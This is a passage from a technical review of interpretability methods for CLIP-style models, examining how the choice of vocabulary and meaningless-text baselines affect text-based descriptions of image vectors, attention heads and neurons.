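User studies tend to favor methods that caption the image well. Bhalla and colleagues showed people 20 ImageNet images with six concepts each, and participants rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two concept-bottleneck methods. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report that users found EXPLAIN-R's explanations more relevant, complete and useful than those of the method they compared it with. But people in such studies can check the words only against the photograph. If BLIP-2 correctly names an object that CLIP's vector barely encodes, including that word raises the rating but makes the explanation of CLIP worse.

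## What happens when the vocabulary is changed

Most studies use one vocabulary throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of a description comes from the model and how much from the vocabulary. A few researchers have kept the method fixed and changed the vocabulary. The ranking of hand-built, automatic and machine-generated vocabularies varied across their results. The number of entries and how well they suit the test images seem to matter more than how the vocabulary was made.

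### All three kinds on the same videos

Peirone and colleagues compared all three kinds of vocabulary by training GRACE on the same video clips with each one and testing the results in two ways.

The similarity test uses 610 pairs of videos. People rated each pair from 1 to 5 for likeness in five respects, such as main action and location, and the test averages the correlation with these ratings over all five. The retrieval test has 39,000 questions with five clips each. The clips come from different videos in some questions and from the same video in others, which is much harder.

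| Vocabulary | Kind | Entries | Correlation with ratings | Retrieval, different videos (%) | Retrieval, same video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D taxonomy | Hand-built | 700 | 0.510 | 81.35 | 35.43 |
| EgoClip words | Automatic | 2,139 | 0.563 | 82.08 | 36.06 |
| Human-activity concepts | Machine-generated | 414 | 0.523 | 80.28 | 34.76 |
| Encoder without GRACE | – | – | 0.517 | 84.88 | 37.64 |

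The automatic vocabulary, with 2,139 words, has the highest correlation. With 610 pairs, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Testing the vocabularies on the same pairs cancels part of this error, so the automatic vocabulary's lead is probably real. The difference between the other two, 0.510 and 0.523, is too small to interpret.

Retrieval accuracy varies by less than two points across the vocabularies, but it rises with the number of entries. On different videos, GRACE scores 2.8 points below the unmodified encoder with 2,139 words, 3.5 below with 700 concepts and 4.6 below with 414. The caption words may also have a slight advantage because the test clips come from Ego4D, the collection whose captions supplied them.

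GRACE's published lead over other methods on the similarity test depends on the 2,139-word list. With the 700 concepts, its correlation is 0.510, almost identical to the 0.509 reported for SpLiCE and slightly below the encoder's 0.517. The headline retrieval results match those for the 700 concepts, so the headline similarity and retrieval scores come from two different models.

### Why similarity depends on the list more than retrieval does

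The two tests use different outputs of GRACE. Retrieval uses the rebuilt vector, and many different sets of words can rebuild roughly the same vector. The similarity test compares the weights themselves, entry by entry, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two videos with weights p and q,

$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j},\qquad m_j=\tfrac12(p_j+q_j)$$

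The divergence is 0 if the videos have identical weights and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they share no entries. It also depends on the vocabulary list.

| Video | "kitchen" | "mop" | "scrub" | "chop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping a floor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scrubbing a pan | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chopping onions | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The divergence between mopping and scrubbing is 0.05, and between mopping and chopping it is 0.28. If "mop" and "scrub" are both replaced with "clean", as in the hand-built taxonomy, the divergence between mopping and scrubbing drops to 0, while that between mopping and chopping stays at 0.28. The grouped list therefore no longer separates the mopping and scrubbing videos, although people would probably rate them as similar but not identical.

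Near-synonyms therefore help in this test, provided that GRACE spreads some weight over them. If it put the whole 0.4 on "mop" for one video and on "scrub" for the other, the two videos would appear as different as mopping and chopping. Peirone and colleagues likewise attribute the longer list's advantage to finer-grained decompositions.

### Separating length from source

The caption words might have done best because they came from captions or because there were more of them. Peirone and colleagues also trained GRACE on pruned versions of the same list, made with the singular-value procedure that keeps the words whose vectors differ most from one another.

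| List | Entries | Correlation with ratings | Weight on the 50 strongest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EgoClip words | 2,139 | 0.563 | 73% |
| Pruned, keeping 90% of the squared length | 343 | 0.514 | 99% |
| Pruned, keeping 50% | 79 | 0.421 | 100% |

At 343 entries, the list of words from human captions no longer outperforms GPT-5.4's list of 414 concepts, which scored 0.523. The two lists do about equally well, so the caption list's advantage seems to have come from its length.

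However, pruning does more than shorten the list. It favours words with unusual vectors and discards near-synonyms, both of which the similarity test rewards. The 343 most frequent words, or 343 drawn at random, might have scored higher or lower. It would also help to run the reverse experiment by asking GPT-5.4 for about 2,000 concepts and checking whether the correlation rises to 0.56.

The taxonomy's 700 concepts did no better than the 343 pruned words, so length alone does not explain how well a vocabulary performs. Both lists derive from the same captions, but the taxonomy merges words that people consider related, while pruning leaves each surviving word unchanged. Two lists of equal length can therefore preserve different distinctions.

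Peirone and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary can be compressed heavily without a significant loss of performance. That conclusion is generous, because the fall from 0.563 to 0.514 removes GRACE's whole advantage over the unmodified encoder. Pruning does give readers a more complete account in fewer words, though one that agrees less well with people's judgements. With 343 entries, the 50 strongest words hold practically all the weight, whereas with 2,139 they hold less than three quarters of it. The 100% for the shortest list means little, because 50 words are most of its 79 entries.

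### Captions of ImageNet or captions from the web

For still images, Peirone and colleagues compared two automatic vocabularies by training GRACE on ImageNet with each. One contains the 18,490 concepts from BLIP-2's captions of ImageNet, and the other contains the 15,000 words and phrases from LAION's web captions. Performance is again classification accuracy for the first three datasets and caption retrieval for the last two. All figures are percentages.

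| Dataset | Performance, ImageNet captions | Performance, web captions | Faithfulness, ImageNet captions | Faithfulness, web captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.04 | 47.36 | 60.15 | 59.87 |
| Food101 | 62.67 | 61.60 | 66.83 | 64.84 |
| Flowers102 | 32.14 | 25.11 | 41.78 | 31.92 |
| Flickr30k | 48.48 | 48.24 | 55.24 | 55.19 |
| COCO | 41.80 | 41.32 | 54.78 | 54.38 |

They describe the results as similar on all benchmarks and conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary. That holds for ImageNet and for the everyday photographs in Flickr30k and COCO, where the differences are mostly below one point. Differences in implementation can evidently matter more than this change of vocabulary. EXPLAIN-R's original accuracy on ImageNet was 52.37%, but Peirone and colleagues got 50.77% when they adapted it to their own set-up.

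Flowers102 is an exception. The LAION web vocabulary lowers GRACE's accuracy there by 7 points, more than a fifth of its accuracy with the other list, and its faithfulness by almost 10. The dataset has several thousand test photographs, so sampling error is far too small to explain this. The LAION list is somewhat shorter and keeps only the most frequent words and phrases on the web, so it may include few words for petals and blossoms.

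Another version of GRACE, which also learns from captions during training, complicates the result. Its accuracy on flowers is almost the same with either list, at 28.82% with the ImageNet list and 28.57% with the web list. Learning from captions lowered accuracy by more than 3 points with one list and raised it by more than 3 with the other, so one run of each version is not enough to measure the effect of the vocabulary precisely. The faithfulness results are more consistent, with the ImageNet list ahead by 2 to 10 points on both food and flowers in both versions of GRACE.

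GRACE and SpLiCE used different vocabularies in the earlier comparison. These figures include GRACE with the web vocabulary, so the two methods can also be compared on what appears to be the same vocabulary.

| Dataset | SpLiCE's faithfulness | GRACE's lead with its own list | GRACE's lead with the web list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.33 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Food101 | 51.80 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Flowers102 | 26.12 | 15.7 | 5.8 |

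GRACE still leads on all three datasets, so its advantage does not come only from a better vocabulary. On flowers, though, the vocabulary accounts for nearly two thirds of the lead.

EXPLAIN-R's faithfulness also depends on where its vocabulary and training images come from. When both come from the target dataset, it is 37.73% on Flowers102 and 63.62% on Food101. When both come from ImageNet, it is 16.59% and 45.81%. These gaps are larger than any between GRACE's two lists, but the training images changed along with the words, so the gaps don't show how much the words alone contribute.

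### Sentences against single words

Testing TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues controlled for length from the start. They compared GPT-3.5's 3,498 general sentences with the same number of common English words, repeating the projection test on ImageNet with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 entries per head. The sentences gave higher accuracy than the words at all six lengths. (They also beat random vectors.)

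This shows that the sentences are better suited to the task, but not that a language model is a better source than a word count. The lists differ in at least three ways besides their source:

- Every sentence is supposed to describe a picture, while the most common words include many that can't, such as "of".
- The sentences resemble captions, on which CLIP's text encoder was trained, and bare words mostly do not.
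- A sentence can combine several properties, so ten sentences may contain more information than ten words.

A fairer comparison would use the 3,498 most frequent words in image captions, each placed in a template such as "A photo of a ...". If the sentences still performed better, the case for the language model would be much stronger.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tried their class-specific vocabulary of 28,767 sentences about ImageNet's classes. It gave higher accuracy than the general sentences when each head had only a few descriptions, and about the same accuracy at 60. The similar accuracy at 60 is not very informative, because 60 independent directions cover nearly all of a head's output space whichever list they come from. The differences at 10 or 20 descriptions are more relevant, and a person might actually read lists that short.

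Even that comparison mixes two advantages of the class-specific list. The list is eight times longer, so TextSpan has more candidates to choose from, and it covers exactly the classes that the accuracy test uses. A head that separates dog breeds matters for ImageNet, and a list with dozens of sentences about each breed can describe that separation well. The same list might do worse than the general one on photographs of buildings or on medical scans.

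Gandelsman and colleagues made a similar comparison for neurons, with different controls. They described the neurons in layer 9 of a small CLIP model using either about 28,000 class-specific sentences, the 10,000 most common English words, or the 30,000 most common. They then replaced each neuron's direction with one rebuilt from 4 to 128 texts and measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. Sentences gave higher accuracy than words, but the gap disappeared as the number of texts grew.

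The sentences' fit to the test data can explain their advantage over the 30,000 words, because the sentences are about ImageNet's classes and the words are not. The size of the list cannot explain it, since the word list is slightly longer. The gap probably closes with 128 texts because that many let the algorithm come close to almost any direction in a space of 512 dimensions, so the quality of each text matters less.

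Comparing the two word lists shows the effect of length more clearly, because they have the same source and form, and the longer list contains the shorter one. However, Gandelsman and colleagues comment only on the difference between sentences and words when they discuss the results.

### The same neuron in two vocabularies

Accuracy doesn't show whether two vocabularies lead a reader to the same interpretation. For eight neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues published the top four texts from both the sentences and the 30,000 words. The table paraphrases the sentences for four of these neurons and marks negative weights with a minus sign.

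| Neuron | From the sentences | From the words | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | wooden sled, wooden cutting board, beach accessories, − syringe and surgical mask | woodworking, cedar, heirloom, − swelling | Wood, and perhaps medicine with a minus sign |
| 600 | wiry coat, sleeping bag, camper towing bicycles, jumping Border Terrier | tents, Svalbard, miles, − mountainous | Camping |
| 1517 | chair with a foot pedal, graffiti on a train, − a breed's intelligence, − snow-capped mountains | bus, wheelchairs, − filings, − percussion | Public transport and special chairs |
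| 2002 | sustainable living, train yard, rescue equipment, − snow-covered rooftops | governance, gravel, conserve, − genres | Conservation, at most |

A theme that appears with both vocabularies is unlikely to be an accident of either. "Wooden cutting board" and "cedar" come from unrelated lists, so the neuron's direction very probably has something to do with wood. This check is easy to run because it only requires encoding a second set of texts. However, both lists pass through the same text encoder, so if CLIP places an unrelated concept near wood in the joint space, both descriptions will repeat the error.

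Themes that appear with only one vocabulary are harder to judge. Dogs appear in the descriptions of neurons 600, 1517 and 2914 only when the vocabulary is made of sentences, and the common words chosen for neuron 2914 are about vehicles. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and GPT-3.5 wrote up to 40 sentences for each class, so thousands of the 28,000 sentences are probably about dogs, while few of the common words would be. Either these neurons do respond to dogs and the common words can't describe this well, or matching pursuit picked a dog sentence because so many were available to correct a small remaining error. The images on which each neuron has the largest effect can help to decide between these explanations.

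The overlap also varies widely between neurons. Someone who had only the words for neuron 2002 might conclude that it concerns politics or the environment, while the sentences suggest railways and emergencies. Each list shows only four of the 128 texts in a decomposition, and fuller lists might match better, but readers normally see only the short ones.

### From a few thousand entries to more than a million

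Gentile and colleagues tested SITH with four vocabularies: TextSpan's 3,498 general sentences, SpLiCE's 15,000 web words and phrases, WordNet's 153,000 concepts and ConceptNet's 1.35 million. They described each writing direction in the last four layers with 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts, using COMP, non-negative matching pursuit or simply the most similar entries. ConceptNet gave the highest reconstruction fidelity in all twelve combinations of method and number of concepts.

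The result seems solid because it does not depend on the selection method. It is less clear whether ConceptNet's entries are better, because a vocabulary almost 400 times longer should do better even if they are not. If the direction to be described and all the entries were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match among 3,498 entries would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and the best among 1.35 million about 0.18. With five entries combined, the figures would be roughly 0.26 and 0.38. Real text vectors aren't random, and ConceptNet contains many near-duplicates, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show that part of the improvement would occur without any gain in meaning.

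Testing a random sample of 15,000 ConceptNet entries against SpLiCE's 15,000 would show whether ConceptNet's advantage comes from the quality of its entries or their number. If the sample did worse, the advantage would come only from ConceptNet's size, which would still be a practical reason to use it.

Gentile and colleagues also prefer ConceptNet because it includes unsafe terms and covers many languages, but these advantages matter only for particular purposes. The comparison of vocabularies measures fidelity but not coherence. With 1.35 million candidates, an algorithm is more likely to find an odd phrase that fits numerically by chance, so the longest list might give the best reconstructions but not the most readable descriptions.

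Gentile and colleagues also controlled for vocabulary when comparing SITH with TextSpan. For each writing direction, they retrieved the best-matching photographs from CC12M and had a vision-language model rate how well the photographs fitted SITH's description. They had TextSpan's descriptions rated too, once using its original sentences and once using ConceptNet. With both vocabularies, they found TextSpan's explanations coarser than SITH's and unable to capture everything a head does.

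A richer vocabulary therefore did not close the gap between the methods. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing one list for a whole head with a description of one direction. The list has to cover up to 64 writing directions, so it's bound to fit the images less closely.

### Web words against concepts written for classifiers

Bhalla and colleagues replaced SpLiCE's web vocabulary with a list generated by a language model for earlier work on concept-based classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both zero-shot accuracy and the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt vectors fell significantly. TextSpan had the opposite result, with the language-model list doing better than the automatically compiled one. However, the two automatically compiled lists were very different, as TextSpan's came from general English text and SpLiCE's from captions.

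The drop in accuracy may have a simple explanation that has little to do with how well the list describes images. SpLiCE chooses its weights by minimising ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ∑w. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every non-zero weight is zero, which gives

$$c_j\cdot z-c_j\cdot Cw=\lambda\qquad\text{for every selected entry } c_j$$

The image's dot product with each selected entry therefore falls by the same amount, λ. In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, with λ = 0.2, the score for "dog" falls from 0.89 to 0.69 and the score for "beach" from 0.44 to 0.24. If "dog" and "beach" were class names, the reconstruction would preserve the difference between their scores.

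A vocabulary that contains the class names has a built-in advantage in zero-shot classification. Its vectors match the classifier's only approximately, because classification puts the names into a template and SpLiCE centres its vectors. The gain on ImageNet when Bhalla and colleagues added its class names to their vocabulary is consistent with this advantage. Many of CIFAR-100's class names are everyday words, such as "woman" and "camel", that a list of 10,000 common caption words is likely to include. Lists for concept bottlenecks usually exclude class names on purpose.

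The drop in cosine similarity is better evidence for the web vocabulary, because class names play no special role in that measure. Vocabulary length could still explain part of the drop, since concept lists for classifiers are often much shorter than 15,000 entries.

The same experiment also measured agreement with human captions on COCO, which is the closest of the three measures to what a reader of the descriptions cares about. Bhalla and colleagues encoded the words of each caption and computed the Hausdorff distance between these and the words that SpLiCE selected. This is the distance from the worst-matched word in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other, so a single odd word can determine the score. When discussing the change of vocabulary, they mention a decline only in accuracy and cosine similarity.

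### Which differences come from the source

To show that one source of descriptions is better than another, an experiment should compare lists of similar length and form that suit the test images equally well.

| Comparison | Similar length? | Similar form? | Similar fit to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE: pruned caption words and GPT-5.4's concepts | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| GRACE: ImageNet captions and web captions | Roughly | Roughly | Not on ImageNet |
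| TextSpan: general sentences and common words | Yes | No | No, many words are not visual |
| TextSpan: class-specific and general sentences | No | Yes | No |
| Neurons: class-specific sentences and 30,000 words | Yes | No | No |
| SITH: ConceptNet and three shorter lists | No | Partly | Yes |
| SpLiCE: web words and concepts for classifiers | Probably not | Roughly | No |

Only the first comparison comes close to meeting all three conditions, and it showed no clear difference between human captions and text from a language model. It covers one method, one benchmark and lists of about 400 entries, so it is weak evidence that the source never matters. The general sentences probably do have an advantage over common words, but it could come from their form or visual content rather than their source.

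The hand-built taxonomy, which has 700 entries, had the lowest similarity score of the three unpruned lists tested with GRACE. The largely hand-built ConceptNet, which has 1.35 million entries, had the highest fidelity with SITH. Because the two lists differ so much in size, these results provide little evidence about the value of human judgement in building a vocabulary.

The effect of vocabulary length is better supported, because the pruning experiment changed the number of words without changing their source. Longer lists improved reconstruction and agreement with similarity ratings, but they also spread the weight over more words than a person is likely to read, so this result is not a reason to use the longest list for every purpose.

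A better experiment would vary the source and form of the vocabulary independently. It could take entries from captions and from a language model, write each set as both words and sentences, and cut all four lists to the same length. Methods that need no training, such as TextSpan, SITH and SpLiCE, would require little computation beyond encoding the new texts. The experiment should also include images from a specialised subject, since the two caption vocabularies looked interchangeable except when GRACE was used to classify flowers.

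## Whether the meaning of the words matters

The previous section compared only vocabularies of meaningful text. To test how much the meaning itself contributes, researchers have replaced real descriptions with random vectors, random words or strings of random characters. With enough entries, these meaningless vocabularies can do about as well as meaningful ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the words are right, unless a meaningless list of the same length scores clearly worse.

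### The argument from good reconstruction

Researchers often treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the selected words fit. Peirone and colleagues rebuild the image vector from GRACE's concepts in order to ensure that the concepts are relevant to the image. Gentile and colleagues use reconstruction fidelity to measure how faithfully the concepts capture a singular vector's meaning. The argument behind this has three premises:

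1. The text directions of the selected words rebuild the vector closely, or at least preserve the model's predictions.
2. Words with the wrong meaning would not have done so.
3. A word's text direction represents the word's meaning even when the vector it is compared with comes from inside the image encoder.

If all three hold, the selected words describe what the vector encodes. Experiments usually measure only the first.

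The third premise is that each word belongs with its vector. Suppose someone encoded a vocabulary and then shuffled the labels, so that the vector for "violin" was labeled "red". The algorithm would select the same vectors with the same weights. Reconstruction fidelity, prediction faithfulness, zero-shot accuracy and the agreement between GRACE's weights and people's ratings of video similarity would not change, because none of them uses the labels. Coherence ratings would fall sharply, but they depend only on the words and weights, so they don't test the premise either. The link between a word and its vector comes from the text encoder and is assumed during reconstruction.

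Meaningless vocabularies can test only the second premise. If random entries reconstruct the vector as well as real words do, the real words' success is not evidence that their meaning matters.

### Counting dimensions

Because each head in the large version of CLIP writes into only about 64 of 768 dimensions, a long list of directions can easily approximate its outputs. If a vector c lies in a space of D dimensions, the span of m random directions in that space contains, on average, this much of its squared length:

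$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{Proj}(c)\|^2=\frac{m}{D}\,\|c\|^2$$

The formula holds for any c because a random span has no preferred direction. It therefore also gives the expected share of a head's variance.

| Number of random directions | Share of variance, directions within the head's 64 dimensions | Share of variance, directions anywhere in the 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 31% | 2.6% |
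| 40 | 63% | 5.2% |
| 60 | 94% | 7.8% |

These figures are for directions chosen at random. TextSpan picks the best entries from thousands, so it would do better even with a random vocabulary. Among 3,498 random vectors in 64 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of a little over 0.4, compared with about 0.13 in 768 dimensions.

Gandelsman and colleagues report 72.77% accuracy with 60 descriptions per head, but we can learn little about the descriptions from this figure. Mean-ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy to 74.12%, so projecting the heads onto their descriptions and mean-ablating the earlier attention layers lowers it by only another 1.35 points. Almost any 60 independent directions within each head's space should give nearly the same accuracy. Lists of 10 or 20 descriptions leave out most of the space, so accuracy depends much more on which directions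 they cover.

The same reasoning helps explain why random vectors often rebuilt single images as closely as SpLiCE's words did. By a rough calculation, 20 entries chosen from 15,000 random directions can rebuild an arbitrary vector of 512 numbers with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Much of a moderate fidelity score can therefore come from having so many entries to choose from.

### TextSpan's random vectors

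Gandelsman and colleagues found that the general sentences gave higher ImageNet accuracy than 3,498 random Gaussian vectors at every length tested, from 10 to 60 entries per head.

How much this result means depends on whether TextSpan projected the random vectors into the space of the head's outputs, as it does with text vectors. If it did, 60 random vectors would span nearly all of that space, and the comparison is fair. If it did not, they would cover only about 8% of the variance, and almost any text could do better. The published algorithm projects every vocabulary, so it probably projected the random vectors too, but Gandelsman and colleagues don't confirm this for the baseline. They plot the accuracies but comment only on the order of the vocabularies, although the size of the gap at 10 and 20 entries is the most informative part of the result.

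A clear gap at 10 entries would still have two possible explanations. The individual sentences may correctly describe what varies in the head's output. Alternatively, text vectors in general may lie closer than Gaussian vectors to the directions in which images differ, because contrastive training aligned them with images. In that case, the sentences would do better as a group even if many of the selected ones were poor labels.

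Two other baselines would help separate these explanations. Applying a single random rotation to the whole vocabulary would preserve all similarities between entries but break their relation to images. Encoding meaningless strings with CLIP's text encoder would keep the vectors in the region where text vectors lie. The sentences also beat the list of common English words, which partly serves the purpose of the second baseline.

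### Random words in zero-shot classification

The best-known experiments with meaningless text concern classification. In 2022 Menon and Vondrick introduced a method, usually called DCLIP, that uses GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and adds them to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". An image's score for a class is its average similarity to that class's descriptions. The method improved accuracy, and the descriptions seemed to explain why CLIP chose a class.

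*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced WaffleCLIP, which replaces the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj". The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for a small version of CLIP.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
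| Random selection of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03 |

On two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than the random text. Most of the improvement over plain class names evidently doesn't require the descriptions to describe the class accurately, or even to make sense.

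Roth and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to averaging. The vector for one prompt reflects both the class and the accidents of its wording. If the vector for prompt i is c + eᵢ, where c belongs to the class and eᵢ to the wording, then averaging n prompts leaves c unchanged, while independent wording effects shrink by a factor of √n. With the 30 random additions they use, this factor is about 5.5. Adding noise directly to the class vectors brought no notable benefit. This fits the explanation, because averaging removes the added noise but leaves the wording effects of the original prompt.

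They then took the highest similarity instead of the average, which should work well if one fitting description is enough to identify the class. Across eleven datasets, accuracy with GPT-3's descriptions fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%.

The meaning of the words still has some effect in these experiments. Descriptions of the wrong class gave lower accuracy than the class names alone. Adding a broad category, as in "a photo of a food", raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than GPT-3's detailed descriptions gave. The category helps when a name is ambiguous ("boxer" can be a dog or an athlete) or vague, as with the satellite-image class "industrial". With these categories included, combining GPT-3's descriptions with random text gave 60.21%, compared with 59.47% for random text alone.

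### Random attributes in a trained classifier

Yan and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained concept bottlenecks with a linear classifier on CUB's bird photographs, using attributes without class names. With 512 attributes, random phrases such as "boy champagne" gave the same accuracy as attributes generated by GPT-3. With 256, the random phrases were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

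Yan and colleagues' explanation is that random text vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so as many of them as there are dimensions preserve all the information in an image vector. CLIP's text vectors are not really perpendicular, since they share a narrow cone, but the argument only needs them to be independent. Let T be the matrix of text vectors, v the image vector scaled to length 1, and a = Tv the list of scores. If T contains 512 independent vectors of 512 numbers, it has an inverse, and any linear classifier W on the image vector has an exact equivalent on the scores:

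$$Wv=(WT^{-1})\,a$$

Training can therefore recover whatever the image vector contains, and "boy champagne" is only a coordinate. With 64 scores, some information must be lost, so it matters which attributes are kept.

A third list, which combined colours with the word "wings", supports this account. At 512 entries it did worse than random phrases, because phrases like "orange wings" have similar vectors and together cover less of the space. When the lists were short, it did better than random phrases, presumably because wing colour is at least relevant to birds.

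Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% accuracy on CUB with 32 attributes chosen by their search, while LaBo reached 60.93% with 200. Short lists of well-chosen attributes can clearly be informative. But the search used the images' class labels, while the random phrases in the comparison were drawn without them. Running the same search over a large pool of random phrases would show how much of the advantage comes from the attributes' meaning and how much from the search.

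### Selecting from meaningless text

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, include this kind of control for a different selection method. To stop the averaging effect from helping, they keep the class name in a single prompt per class and remove it from the descriptions, so a crust description for apple pie is just "crispy brown crust". They then adjust the weight of the class-name prompt relative to the descriptions.

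Their method selects descriptions in three steps:

1. Use the class names alone to find the few most likely classes for an image.
2. Look up how similar each description is, on average, to labelled training images of each of these classes.
3. For each candidate class, keep the descriptions that match its images better than they match those of the other candidates.

The table compares this selection with the descriptions GPT-3 wrote for each class. The last column gives the results of applying the same selection to random character strings. EuroSAT consists of satellite images, Places365 of scenes and DTD of textures. All figures are accuracies in percent, with the best weight for the class name in each case.

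| Dataset | Class name only | GPT-3's own descriptions | Selected descriptions | Selected random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 62.57 | 62.18 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 51.79 | 53.80 | 52.31 |
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 43.31 | 49.89 | 40.82 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 39.91 | 42.64 | 40.44 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.09 | 47.23 | 44.73 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.37 | 66.12 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that meaning helps if the descriptions are selected correctly. The results for satellite images support this well, since selected descriptions add 9 points and selected random characters add nothing. Real descriptions also have a clear advantage on scenes, textures and birds. On flowers, however, random characters provide more than nine tenths of the gain. A string of characters can happen to lie slightly closer to one flower's images than to those of similar flowers, and labelled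 images let the method find such strings. An entry can therefore distinguish classes reliably without describing them.

A harsher test gave the class-name prompt no weight. Descriptions assigned to classes at random scored 0.08% on ImageNet, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Descriptions assigned by a language model scored 11.65%, and selected descriptions scored 50.16%. The difference between the first two figures is good evidence that the descriptions' meaning carries information. The third figure is harder to compare because its method still uses class names to narrow down the candidates, and guessing among five candidates that include the right class would succeed a fifth of the time.

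### From classifying images to labelling directions

WaffleCLIP is weaker evidence about descriptions of heads and neurons than it might seem, because its random words accompany a class name, which supplies the meaning, and the score averages over all of them. A description of a head has no class name, and the reader takes each word as a separate finding. "Foot loud" would therefore be an unacceptable label for a head that responds to colour, even though it does no harm in a prompt about waffles.

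The experiments of Yan and colleagues are more relevant, because the same linear algebra applies to both tasks. Five hundred random phrases preserve an image vector for the same reason that 60 random directions nearly preserve a head's output. Ma and colleagues' results with random characters also point to a problem with selection, because the best meaningless entries score higher when an algorithm has more candidates to choose from. These results imply that reconstruction can't establish that short descriptions of directions are right without a control suited to the claim, but they don't imply that the descriptions are wrong.

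| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The selected words explain a direction better than arbitrary entries would | Meaningless entries, with the same vocabulary size, projection, algorithm and list length |
| Descriptions improve classification through their meaning | As many prompts with random text, and a test without class names |
| Selected descriptions express differences between classes | The same selection from random text, using the same labelled images |
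| A set of vectors has distinct directions that are worth naming | The same vectors, each rotated at random |
| A component has the role that its description suggests | Changes to equally many components chosen at random |

Recent work on decompositions has used some of these controls. Zhao and colleagues warn that noise can also produce components that look interpretable, and they test CLIP's vectors against randomly rotated copies. One of their measures is kurtosis, which is high when most images have values near zero along a direction and a few have very large ones. One would expect this pattern if the direction stood for something that few images contain. But the test doesn't cover the names, which they assign afterwards using the closest entries from an existing list of descriptions, so a direction can pass and still get the wrong name.

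Gentile and colleagues measured a model's accuracy with a layer's singular vectors rebuilt from words, and compared it with the model's accuracy without the output of any head in that layer. This shows how much the layer matters for accuracy, but not how much the choice of words matters. Their comparison of four vocabularies doesn't show this either, because all four contain real concepts. Rebuilding the singular vectors from equally long lists of random entries would test it.

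A baseline with meaningless entries would be especially useful for methods with trained parts, such as GRACE. On still images, GRACE compares each image with 18,490 vocabulary entries in a 512-dimensional space, so the similarity scores would determine the image vector completely even if the entries were random. GRACE's gates and rotation could then adapt to those entries during training. Retraining GRACE with a vocabulary of random vectors would show how much of its retrieval accuracy and agreement with human ratings depends on real words.

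## Whether a description names what the direction does

A baseline with meaningless entries can show that real words do better than arbitrary ones, but not that a particular word is the right name. Calling an attention head a "location" head can mean any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Let d be a direction and x(I) the dot product of d with a head's output for image I. A description correlates with d if x(I) tends to be higher for images that fit the description. The direction represents the described property if x(I) changes when only that property changes, and stays roughly constant when other parts of the picture change. The model uses d as a representation of the property if its answers depend on x(I) in the way one would expect if x(I) carried that property.

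A direction described as "beach" could instead encode pale yellow ground under a blue sky. Photographs of beaches would then give high values, but a wheat field would score about as high. Even a direction that does encode beaches could be irrelevant to telling dogs from cats. It directly affects that choice only if its dot products with the two class names' text vectors differ.

### Images that fit the words

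To check for correlation, Gandelsman and colleagues took descriptions that TextSpan had selected for a head and searched ImageNet's validation images for those where the head's output best matched each description. They did this for the top ten descriptions of three randomly chosen heads, and in most cases the best three images fitted the text. But three images out of 50,000 give little information about the rest. For example, a direction described as "beach" could rank three beaches first and still give wheat fields high values.

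In another search, they took one image and looked for others for which the same head produced a similar output. In one example, the search returned pictures of black-and-white objects for a colour head and pictures with two objects for a counting head. This is better evidence because the words played no part in choosing the images, though it comes from a few selected examples.

Gentile and colleagues also tested SITH on images, without using the descriptions to find them. For each writing direction, they selected the CC12M images whose class token at that layer was most similar to it, and a vision-language model then rated how well those images fit the description. The ratings were high in each of the last four layers and highest in the last. However, the class token contains the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, so a high rating is evidence that the direction corresponds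 to the words, but not that this particular head wrote the direction for those images. It would also help to know how the model rates the images when they are paired with the description of a different direction from the same head.

GRACE's weights track human ratings of how similar two videos are, but Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is not causal evidence. Two videos filmed in kitchens can get similar weights, and people can rate them as similar, regardless of what the encoder uses to tell them apart.

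### From correlation to representation

Some evidence narrows down what a direction could be responding to. A head's output is a sum over image patches, so Gandelsman and colleagues could measure how much each patch contributes along a chosen text direction. For one photograph, the description with the largest coefficient in head 13 of layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing patches were those showing the Eiffel Tower. The head was therefore probably not responding to the sky or the people in the street. This measurement can't separate properties that occupy the same patches, so the head may encode the landmark, the type of structure or the city.

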